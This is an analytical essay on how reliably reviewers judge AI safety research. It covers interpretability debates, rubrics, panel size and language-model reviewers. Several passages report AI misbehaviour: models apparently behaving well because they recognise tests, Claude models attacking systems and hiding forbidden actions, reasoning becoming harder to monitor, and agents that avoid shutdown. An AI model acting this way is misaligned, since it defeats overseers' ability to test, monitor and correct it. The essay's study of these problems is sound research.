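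Here too, respondents' worries were related to their beliefs about where the technology is heading. About half thought that AGI was inevitable. They were much more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and much less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent).

### Who sits on the panel

Suppose that reviewers hold one of two views. Those with view A fear misaligned AI, and give a proposal on alignment 8 points and a proposal on preventing concentrations of power 5. Those with view B fear the people who will control AI, and give the same proposals 3 and 7. Nobody is careless, and everyone would give the same scores again next month. The average scores of a panel of five then depend only on its membership:

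| Reviewers with view A | Alignment proposal | Power proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Replacing one reviewer can reverse the decision. If a funder draws panels at random from a pool split evenly between the two views, two panels will choose different proposals half the time, as often as if each had tossed a coin.

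Larger panels partly solve this by making decisions much more consistent. With 51 reviewers from the same pool, the alignment proposal would win only about 13 per cent of the time. But if 70 per cent of the pool held view A, it would win about 97 per cent of the time. A large panel reliably reflects the balance of opinion in the pool, and the people who choose whom to invite determine that balance.

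The effect in practice is surely weaker, since real reviewers are noisier than this and the measured links between beliefs and priorities are modest. But real pools can also be more lopsided. If a conference drew five reviewers at random from the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' question, the chance that none had named existential risk as their main worry would be 84 per cent. With the broader count of 12 per cent, it would still be 53 per cent. A panel of summit attendees would be at the other extreme, since none of them put the risk below 5 per cent.

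An average hides these differences, as it did for the divisive areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Pooling the final forecasts of Rosenberg and colleagues' 22 participants would give a mean risk of about 12 per cent and a median of 2.2 per cent, but both figures depend on the decision to recruit equal numbers from each side. The summit organisers handled misaligned takeover better by reporting the answers of people who expect AGI early separately from those of people who expect it late. A funder could separate review scores in a similar way, but would first have to ask the reviewers what they believe about the danger.

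## Changing verdicts on interpretability research

If a field backs a research agenda for years and then changes course, its first verdict may have been poor, or it may have been sensible until new evidence appeared. Interpretability research is a useful case because several people who backed or attacked it between 2023 and 2026 published their reasons at the time. They judged whether the research would make advanced AI less dangerous, mostly in prose without scores.

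*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys a field that tries to explain how a neural network computes its answers by identifying the parts involved and how they fit together. The main argument that this reduces existential risk is that it could expose deception. A developer who sees only a model's behaviour can't easily distinguish a model that shares human aims from one that behaves well because it expects to be tested. If researchers could read a model's goals or plans from its internal workings, they could identify the second kind before anyone relied on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once listed 20 such "theories of impact", which also included better regulation and better forecasts of what future systems will do.

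### The case against, in 2023

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, rejected most of Nanda's list, mainly because other methods would probably do nearly every job on it better. To find out whether a model deceives people, for example, researchers can prompt it in many ways and compare the answers, or read the reasoning it writes out before answering (its chain of thought). Segerie expected that the first human-level AIs would have to reason in plain English to plan anything as complicated as a takeover, and concluded that interpretability was not urgent. Segerie gave this prediction a 60 per cent chance of being right, while Fabien Roger, who had set it out as a set of hypotheses, gave it 20 per cent.

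In the post, Segerie also questioned whether researchers could ever explain a whole model. One of the best-known results explained why a small language model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" in a certain type of sentence, but not why those two names are the candidates. Segerie argued that even with a complete list of the concepts inside a model, nobody could tell which were dangerous. For example, a component that responds to pictures of guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun.

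Some people also worried that understanding how models work might help companies build more powerful ones, and that a partial understanding might give developers a false sense of control.

Well-informed people disagreed widely in the replies. Richard Ngo called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning. He objected to asking for its uses in advance, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research. Segerie had also quoted Evan Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger replied that the alternatives looked even harder.

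Ryan Greenblatt's view of mechanistic interpretability was closer to Segerie's. He thought it would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. He estimated that a good enough explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, and would have to account for 90 per cent of what training had put into each part of the model. He guessed that one of the better explanations then available, of how an image model detects curves, accounted for well under 10 per cent.

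Part of this dispute was about how likely success has to be to justify the research. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* notes that anyone who rejects the research entirely has to show that, in the vast majority of possible futures, it would not noticeably improve safety. Someone who thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a disaster may agree with Segerie about most of the obstacles and still want to fund it.

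Segerie also complained that interpretability attracted too many newcomers. Fourteen of the 16 final projects on a training course in June 2023 were about it. One of the course's organisers replied that participants had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers, and that working on the subject was good practice in engineering. That is a reasonable defence of the course, but it means the projects were not independent judgments about risk.

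### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the later evidence concerned one technique. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read the model neuron by neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity x as a sum of a few items from a very long list of "features":

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the model's internal space that ideally corresponds to one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero.

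In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a paper on features it had found in one of its large commercial models. Stephen Casper had already given probabilities for ten things the paper might achieve (*EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research*, 2024). The paper achieved all of those he had thought more likely than not and none of the others. For instance, it identified features relevant to safety, but did not show that autoencoders could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods.

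Casper nevertheless wrote that the paper "underperformed" expectations, and began to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability work was partly public relations. The score is weak evidence of underperformance. Casper calculated it by subtracting the sum of the predicted probabilities from the number of achievements. The paper achieved three and scored −0.74, so Casper had expected 3.74. If the three successes had probabilities of about 90 per cent, the other seven must have averaged about 15 per cent, and the total would typically vary by about one through chance alone, which is more than the shortfall of 0.74.

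The same research made Segerie more hopeful. In a later review of the 2023 post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. The review graded the old claims by how likely they were to have been right:

| Claim made in 2023 | Segerie's later estimate that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | Over 90% |
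| Whatever you want from interpretability, you can probably do better without it | 30–70% |
| Auditing models for deception with it is out of reach | 30–70% |
| It could do harm, because it would also be useful for capabilities | 10–30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for public interpretability research | Under 10% |

This looks like a large change of mind about side effects, but its size can't be measured because the original post gave no probabilities for these claims. Segerie had also warned readers in 2023 that the claims leaned toward being too strong.

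In early 2025, new papers questioned whether the features found by autoencoders meant anything, since similar methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random, untrained parameters. Critics compared this to a brain-scanning study that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. In the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update …*, someone asked whether to take the criticism seriously. About half the field worked on autoencoders, the poster reasoned, and so many talented people were unlikely to be wrong. But those people had read the same papers and often trained in the same programmes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. One researcher replied that the new findings should hardly change the mind of anyone who already had a modest view of the method.

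In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request missing from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did almost perfectly. Classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team cut back its work on autoencoders.

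Researchers disagreed about how much they could conclude from this. Some count probes as a form of interpretability, in which case the result counts only against autoencoders. Others say that a probe used purely as a classifier explains nothing, so its success means that safety work needs interpretability less than people thought. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should find. Developers have plenty of examples of harmful requests but may have none of a model secretly planning against them, which is where many people had hoped autoencoders would help. Sceptics replied that researchers could create suitable examples with enough effort.

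### Amodei and Hendrycks

Within weeks of the DeepMind result, two prominent people reached nearly opposite conclusions about the field. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that described a race between understanding AI and making it more powerful. He thought recent progress was promising, but worried that very capable systems might arrive before anyone could inspect them properly. Anthropic's goal, as quoted in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

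In May, Dan Hendrycks, co-author of the x-risk sheet, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had produced little. They thought the basic aim was mistaken, because a system as complex as a large neural network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activity, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules.

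These two verdicts are less contradictory than they look. Amodei's depended on how much time was left and how valuable success would be, while Hendrycks and Hiscott's depended on whether full explanation was possible. One person could believe both that the research is urgent and that it is unlikely to produce full explanations. A reviewer scoring the field from 1 to 5 would have to combine these questions in one score, which may be part of why O'Brien and colleagues' specialists disagreed so sharply about circuit analysis at about the same time.

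Casper, Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey all co-authored Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems. People can evidently agree on which problems a field has not solved and still disagree about whether researchers should keep working on them.

### From full explanation to practical use

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems they saw as bearing directly on whether advanced AI goes well, with measurable tasks to check their progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That model did well on tests for misbehaviour, but often appeared to know that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers did not need a complete explanation of the model to suppress the internal signals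 associated with this awareness, and when they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more.

In making the pivot, DeepMind's researchers applied a standard that at least one of them had stated before the results came in. In the 2023 debate, Rohin Shah, also at DeepMind, had replied to Segerie that practical tasks keep researchers honest, because researchers who don't really understand the model will fail at them.

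Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but was now concentrating on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better. Anthropic had begun to build monitors on these tools, though Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

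Lindsey's other reasons concerned the need for interpretability research. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". The chain of thought was also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

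*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new standard, which requires research to beat simple baselines on today's tasks. It argues that research will then survive because it improves a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It also warns that a tool meant to put a model's thoughts into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Orgad, Barez and colleagues take the opposite side in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They think the field has lacked suitable criteria more than new methods, and would judge research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. Interest in the field continues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks in 2026 about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

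### Which questions the evidence answered

The evidence is most informative about tractability. Well-funded teams worked for several years without fully explaining a large model, and the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic no longer have this as their main goal. On this point, Segerie, Greenblatt and Hendrycks look right so far. A full explanation may still be possible. Chris Olah, who founded much of the field, had suggested that AI might eventually have to automate the work, and AI systems are far more capable now than they were in 2023.

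The usefulness of interpretability has to be tested one task at a time, and the results are mixed. Autoencoders were worse than a simpler method at spotting harmful requests, but researchers have used a model's internal signals to question its good test results. Neither result shows whether interpretability would expose a capable model that was hiding its aims. To test that, researchers would need a model whose hidden aims they already knew. They could train a model to deceive, but it might differ from one that learned to deceive by itself.

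Segerie largely withdrew the worry that interpretability would help people build stronger models, since it had not made models much more powerful by then. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the worry was about successful interpretability, and researchers had not yet succeeded enough to test it.

Segerie's 2023 post treated interpretability as less urgent because people would be able to read the models' written reasoning. That worked for a while, and Segerie's later review counted the prediction as probably right. But by the end of 2026, Lindsey was citing the decline of that method as a reason to hurry. Someone who accepted all of Segerie's arguments in 2023 could reasonably have rated work on internal monitors low then and high three years later.

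### Poor judgments or lost bets

The main revisions followed published results, and good judges change their minds when they learn something, so the change of priorities does not prove that the early enthusiasm was unreliable. DeepMind and Anthropic kept working on interpretability but stopped treating one ambitious form of it as their main goal, so a funder who had backed "interpretability" in 2023 was not simply wrong.

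However, later evidence cannot explain why experts disagreed in August 2023. Ngo, Greenblatt, Hubinger and Segerie discussed the same post and had access to the same published research, but differed on whether the agenda was promising. Some of that disagreement is pattern noise, even if each of them reasoned carefully.

It is harder to establish whether the optimists were too optimistic. Suppose they gave full explanation a 30 per cent chance of success, and a wiser judge would have said 10 per cent. The chance of failure was then 70 per cent by the optimists' estimate and 90 per cent by the wiser judge's, so one failure favours the lower estimate by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 12 independent failures in a row. Even if the lower estimate is right, occasional successes would count against it, so the average number of agendas needed is about 26. AI safety has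 not had 26 comparable agendas that clearly succeeded or failed.

Repeated forecasts from the same people would help more quickly. When a forecaster with probability p changes it only in response to real evidence, the following holds on average:

sum of squared changes in p = fall in p(1 − p)

The right-hand side measures how much uncertainty the forecaster has lost. If a forecaster moves from 40 per cent to 70, then to 30, 60 and finally 20, the squared changes add up to 0.50, but p(1 − p) falls only from 0.24 to 0.16. Dramatic news in both directions could explain one such sequence. If the same thing happened on many questions, most of the movement would be occasion noise.

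A useful record would therefore contain many experts' dated probabilities for specific results by set deadlines, updated as the work went on. It would also have to include agendas the experts advised against, or it would have the same selection problem as studies of successful grant applications. Parts of such a record exist. Casper's ten forecasts are the right kind of statement, but they come from one person and cover a single paper published within weeks, and none concerns existential risk. Segerie's review gives probabilities for claims from 2023, most of which had none at the time. The two estimates for legible reasoning, 20 and 60 per cent, were at least written down early.

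Nobody can judge whether Anthropic has met its goal for 2027 until someone defines "most model problems". One option would be to plant known faults in a set of models, then compare how many an independent team finds by looking inside the models with how many another team finds by only talking to them.

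## Attempts to raise agreement: training, rubrics, discussion, larger panels and language models

Dated forecasts would take years to show whose judgment to trust. Funders and conferences have meanwhile tried quicker ways to make reviewers more consistent, including training reviewers, rewording the rating scales, holding discussions, adding reviewers and, lately, letting language models write some of the reviews. Nearly all the measurements come from ordinary scientific review, so they concern disagreement about quality. Whether a method would also reduce disagreement about relevance to existential risk depends on which kind of noise it removes.

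### Training

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, recruited 75 professors of public health and randomly chose some of them to watch an 11-minute training video. The video explained what each point on NIH's scale from 1 to 9 means and how small differences in scores affect funding. It also warned professors not to score proposals the way they mark essays, where 50 per cent is a fail, because the middle of the NIH scale stands for a "good" proposal.

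Everyone then scored four one-sentence descriptions taken from NIH's own guide. One described a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses, which should get a 4. Professors who had seen the video picked the right score 74 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the others. The intraclass correlation was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. Nobody took the test both before and after training, so these figures compare two separate groups. The intervals for the correlations are also wide (0.71 to 0.99 and 0.32 to 0.96) because there were only four descriptions. Experienced reviewers, who had served on 19 panels on average, were no more accurate than novices.

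Nobody in the experiment read a real proposal. The professors did only the last step of a review, which is to turn an opinion into a number. This makes it possible to estimate how much such training could achieve at best. If the errors in the two steps are independent, then

reliability of the score = reliability of the opinion × reliability of the conversion

A single NIH reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.34. If the conversion from opinion to score has a reliability of 0.61, the underlying opinion must have a reliability of 0.34/0.61, or 0.56. Improving the conversion to 0.89 would raise the reliability of the score to 0.56 × 0.89, or 0.50. This is probably an overestimate of what eleven minutes of training can do, large as the gain would be, because the professors could not look at the NIH guide while they answered. Real reviewers can, so their conversions are probably more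 reliable than 0.61 before any training.

Evidence from working reviewers is less encouraging. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports a randomised trial in which reviewers who received individual feedback agreed with each other no more than those who received a general report. Both groups got some feedback, so the trial can't show whether feedback is better than none. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers who took a self-taught course found more errors and rejected more manuscripts, but the effect did not seem to last.

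Training of this kind would raise agreement among AI safety reviewers who have the same opinion of a proposal but use the scale differently, but not among those who hold different theories of the danger. A funder could train all its reviewers in one theory, which would make their scores agree more whether or not the theory was right.

### The words on the scale

The journal *eLife* publishes a short assessment with each article, using a fixed set of words for how significant the findings are and how strong the evidence is. To see whether readers understand these words as intended, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife’s assessment vocabulary*, showed them one at a time to 301 people, nearly all with doctorates. Participants rated each imaginary study from 0 to 100. They did the same for a plainer set of phrases. These are the results for significance,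 with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets:

| *eLife*'s word | Median rating | Plainer phrase | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 94 (86–98) | Very high importance | 90 (84–94) |
| Fundamental | 83 (70–90) | High importance | 80 (75–88) |
| Important | 72 (66–80) | Moderate importance | 50 (48–58) |
| Valuable | 70 (60–80) | Low importance | 15 (10–20) |
| Useful | 60 (50–70) | Very low importance | 8 (4–11) |

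Only 20 per cent of participants put *eLife*'s five words in the intended order, compared with 62 per cent for the plainer phrases. For strength of evidence, the figures were 15 and 67 per cent. Participants rated "convincing" (median 75) and "solid" (74) almost the same, although *eLife* ranks "convincing" higher.

The participants were readers, not reviewers, and never saw the words listed in order. Hardwicke and colleagues suspect that showing the whole scale would help. A reviewer filling in a form normally sees the scale, so this problem mostly arises when someone else reads the verdict. For example, a foundation's board that hears one agenda called "important" and another called "valuable" learns almost nothing about which the reviewers preferred.

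Plain wording sets the order of the grades but not the distance between them. O'Brien and colleagues' survey had the same problem. A scale could instead state the size of the benefit, for example "lowers the chance of extinction by at least a hundredth of a percentage point". Reviewers would then know what they were disagreeing about, though they might well disagree more.

### A rubric for existential risk

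Rubrics split a verdict into smaller questions. The x-risk sheet by Hendrycks and Mazeika has 15 questions, seven answered in writing and eight by ticking a box. Questions 1 to 8 cover how the work would make advanced AI safer and what could stop it from doing so. Questions 9 to 14 cover side effects on AI capabilities, and Question 15 is for remarks.

One of their worked examples is a theoretical paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021). It concerns Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. Roughly, the argument is that most goals are easier to achieve with more options open. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves nine others within reach. If the agent's goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, nine times out of ten the best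 policy is to avoid being switched off.

In the table below, the answers to Questions 1 to 4, 6 and 8 to 10 summarise what Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about the paper. The other answers are plausible, and the last column marks where informed raters could differ.

| Question | Answer | Could informed raters differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How does the work reduce existential risk? | It explains why AIs may seek power, which could build consensus and lead to ways of preventing it | Yes: perfect agents may be a poor guide to trained ones |
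| 2. Which dangers does it reduce directly? | Mainly power-seeking | Yes: the paper analyses the danger but has no method for reducing it |
| 3. Which indirect factors does it affect? | Safety culture and consensus | Yes: people may doubt that a theorem changes many minds |
| 4. In what scenario could it save many lives? | A misaligned AI resists being switched off, and limits on power-seeking stop it | Hardly: any possible scenario will do |
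| 5. Are the results fragile, for instance because of strong assumptions? | No, if the assumptions count as weak | Yes: the agents in the theorems are perfect optimisers |
| 6. Is it implausible that a practical system could far outperform humans at the task? | No: AIs could be much less power-seeking than most people | Yes: it is unclear what the "task" of a theorem is |
| 8. Does the approach trade off against usefulness? | Yes: an AI without ambition may be worth less | Yes: the theorems themselves cost nobody anything |
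| 9. Does it improve safety more than capabilities? | Yes: it is pure theory | Hardly |
| 10. How could it speed up capabilities or the risk? | Not applicable | Yes: a developer could reward an AI for gaining power, as the paper measures it |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as planning or optimisation? | No | Possibly: the theorems are about optimal plans |
| 14. Does it advance safety by advancing capabilities or the study of AI? | No | Possibly: taken literally, any theory of AI advances the study of AI |
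| 7, 11, 13. Does it rely on human reliability, advance a usual capabilities task, or improve a skill that goes with general intelligence? | No | Hardly |

Question 5 matters most, because a rater who thinks the results don't carry over to real systems will also answer Questions 1 and 2 differently. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the paper's assumptions weak, meaning not very restrictive. Alex Turner, its lead author, has since written on the website TurnTrout that its focus on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner adds that a later paper, unlike this one, has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training methods. So even the lead author and two sympathetic readers would probably fill in the sheet differently.

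The borderline boxes leave room for generosity too. In three of the five example sheets, Hendrycks and Mazeika explain why they did not tick a box about capabilities:

- Adversarial training had improved some language models, but in other researchers' work.
- A project on moral behaviour in text games had made a software library more efficient, but this was a minor part of it.
- A method for detecting anomalies might help models learn from less data, but there had been little sign of this so far.

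Each decision is defensible and favours the paper, but a harsher rater could have ticked the box all three times. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote two of the three papers.

They don't report how closely two raters' sheets agree. In 2022, the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk (announced in *neurips ml safety workshop 2022*). Having two sets of judges assess the same entries separately would have measured this agreement. Without that measurement, the best argument for the sheet is that it helps a panel find where its members disagree. For example, two reviewers who give the power-seeking paper a 2 and a 5 may find that they differ only on Question 5, and argue about that.

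### Discussion

At NIH and many other funders, panel members meet to discuss applications before giving their final scores. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line, and describes its effect as somewhat limited. The effect is larger as a share of funded proposals. If a funder supports one proposal in five, and as many proposals move up as down, then discussion causes 5 to 6.5 per cent of all proposals to lose funding, which is equal to a quarter to a third of the number funded.

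It is less clear that the new winners are better. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European research programme, reports that in earlier work discussion reduced disagreement between individual raters but did not make the final score more reliable.

The two findings are easy to reconcile. Imagine three reviewers who give a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before they meet, and suppose that a single review has a reliability of 0.3. After the meeting they all agree, but they could have got there in different ways:

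| What happens in the meeting | Final scores | Reliability of the panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves to the average | 5, 5, 5 | 0.56, the same as before |
| Everyone always follows whoever speaks first | 2, 2, 2 | 0.30 |
| Everyone follows the member who has found a real flaw | 2, 2, 2 | Probably higher than 0.56 |

All three meetings look like perfect agreement to the panel's own members. Only a comparison with a second panel can show whether the discussion helped. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees barely changed during discussion. Sempere's six grant evaluators also moved closer together after talking, but there was no second group to compare them with.

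A favourable result from one national health funder has the same gap. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* reports that agreement seemed to improve after discussion, among both scientists and non-scientists. Panel membership had a clearer effect. After patients and other stakeholders joined the scientists for the second phase of review, only 13 of the top 25 proposals were ones that had been in the top 25 before.

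Discussion can still help when it brings out facts, such as an error in a proof that one reviewer noticed. It is less likely to settle a dispute about how AI would cause a catastrophe. Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued about that for eight weeks and hardly converged, so reviewers who agree after an hour's meeting may be doing so more out of politeness than because of the evidence.

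### Larger panels

Adding reviewers can in principle make the average score more reliable, but it can take many of them. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used data from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, many more than in most studies. For overall impact, they estimated that the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

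By the Spearman-Brown formula, the estimate implies a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer. That is less than a quarter of the 0.34 found across all NIH applications, and the difference has a large effect on the number of reviewers a funder needs:

| Proposals | One reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.5 | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 48 proposals | 0.08 | 12 | 36 |
| All NIH applications | 0.34 | 2 | 6 |

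Range restriction, which Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated with NIH data, probably explains much of the gap, since NIH eventually funded all 48 projects. It may not explain all of it, because the proposals still varied in quality. Half were early versions that NIH had turned down. Forscher and colleagues' reviewers also saw invented names in place of the applicants', so they could not rely on a shared opinion of an applicant's reputation. A funder sorting proposals of widely varying quality can therefore manage with a few reviewers, but one choosing among finalists may need dozens.

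Agreement also varied by criterion. Forscher and colleagues estimate that a funder would need 17 reviewers to rank proposals by significance with a reliability of 0.5, or 21 if the scores themselves have to be comparable. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, and Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were simply counting publications and past grants. Significance is the closest of these criteria to risk relevance, which suggests that a panel on existential risk would need to be at the larger end of the range.

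Even ordinary standards of precision require many reviewers. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* responded to a recommendation that NIH use at least four reviewers per application by calculating that the precision NIH required would take substantially more. In AI safety, the supply of reviewers is a harder limit. A funder that wanted 12 reviews of each of 200 proposals would need 2,400 reviews, or about 45 each if they were split among 53 specialists, the number who answered O'Brien and colleagues' survey. At three hours per review, every specialist would spend more than three working weeks on one funding round. Averaging their scores would also not correct a mistake that all 53 share.

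### Language models as reviewers

Language models could remove the shortage of reviewers, and many reviewers already use them. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference. A detection tool had labelled 21 per cent of these as AI-generated. They also had AI reviewers review 60 of the papers. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

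Two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for two AI reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, with a similarity of 0.553 for Anthropic's Claude and 0.646 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Stock phrases are part of the reason. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1 per cent.

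The scores followed the same pattern. Two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49, but AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15. Two first-round human reviews at ICLR 2025 also correlated at 0.15, so one AI reviewer may predict a human's score about as well as another human does. Adding more AI reviewers is a problem because their scores agree with each other more than with human scores.

If the three correlations are right, what the AI reviewers agree on and what the human reviewers agree on correlate at

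0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.15) = 0.55

Averaging more AI reviews cannot take the correlation with the human consensus (the average score from a very large number of people) above that level. The expected figures are:

| Reviewers averaged | Humans: correlation with the human consensus | AIs: correlation with the human consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The scores of ten AI reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.91 with those of another ten, but would still be less informative about the human consensus than the scores of three people. This calculation is rough, since the AI scores cover only 60 papers and the human figure comes from a different year. Using the higher correlation of 0.33 between final human scores would make the AIs do worse in every row. The human consensus isn't necessarily right, though, and the AIs may have noticed something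 that people miss. Their agreement can't show whether they have, because models trained on similar data would agree with one another whether they shared an insight or a mistake. This problem is more extreme with copies of a single model, which tend to repeat its errors as well as its sound judgments, so asking it a hundred times mostly shows how consistent its answers are.

Authors can also exploit errors that all the reviewers share. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers using their text and an AI review of each, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper and with no new experiments. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the changes were stylistic, with more hedging words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust", while many of the more substantive additions were interpretations that the results did not support.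 The rewriting raised scores from all three models tested, whereas a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next. An author could presumably polish the answers on an x-risk sheet in the same way.

A larger comparison is kinder to one of the models. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, collected 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. They measured each model's agreement with the human ratings by Krippendorff's alpha:

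| Reviewer | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with one another | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| OpenReviewer, trained on real reviews | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But Żurawicki and colleagues picked equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, which widens the range of quality and makes agreement easier. GPT-5's training data may also have included some of the older papers, or news of their acceptance.

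They also tested whether each model's ratings stayed consistent when the instructions changed. GPT-5's ratings under two sets of instructions had an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR papers and 0.47 for NeurIPS papers. For every other model, alpha was close to zero or negative, so those ratings depended more on the wording of the instructions than on the paper. A conference that uses one fixed prompt cannot detect this occasion noise.

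The models in both studies are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. Newer models may review better, but that alone would not make their errors independent. Both studies concern general quality, and neither had models rate how much a paper reduces existential risk. Shared errors seem more likely when models rate that, since many of them have probably learned about AI risk from the same writing.

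Models may be more useful as assistants. GPT-5's reviews covered 93 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted, but it listed about ten weaknesses per paper while the humans listed five or six, and a longer list will cover more. In 2026, NeurIPS began an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without a model, with a model they can use freely, or with one that gives structured help. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them. This will show whether assistance improves individual reviews, but a funder would also want to know whether it makes reviewers' errors more alike.

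### Drawing lots

If no affordable panel can separate the close cases, a funder can use a lottery instead. Forscher and colleagues suggest a lottery among all proposals that meet a threshold of methodological soundness, and cite simulations in which this speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers overlook. A partial lottery can be more selective, because the funder accepts the clearly strong proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots only for the rest.

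One objection to awarding grants by lottery is that it ignores the information in reviewers' scores. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reports that NIH grants with better scores tended to have better outcomes, so a funder who ignores the scores should expect worse projects on average.

How much worse depends on the design. Suppose a funder can support one proposal in ten and averages three reviews of each proposal, each with a reliability of 0.3. The table gives the average merit of the funded proposals, in standard deviations above the mean for all proposals. The last column assumes that each extra standard deviation of merit makes a project ten times as valuable.

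| Method | Merit of the winners | Value of the winners, relative to the average proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top 10% by score | 1.32 | 6.7 times |
| Take the top 5%, then draw the rest from the next 10% | 1.26 | 6.4 times |
| Draw all winners from the top 20% | 1.05 | 4.1 times |
| Draw all winners from the whole pile | 0 | 1 time |

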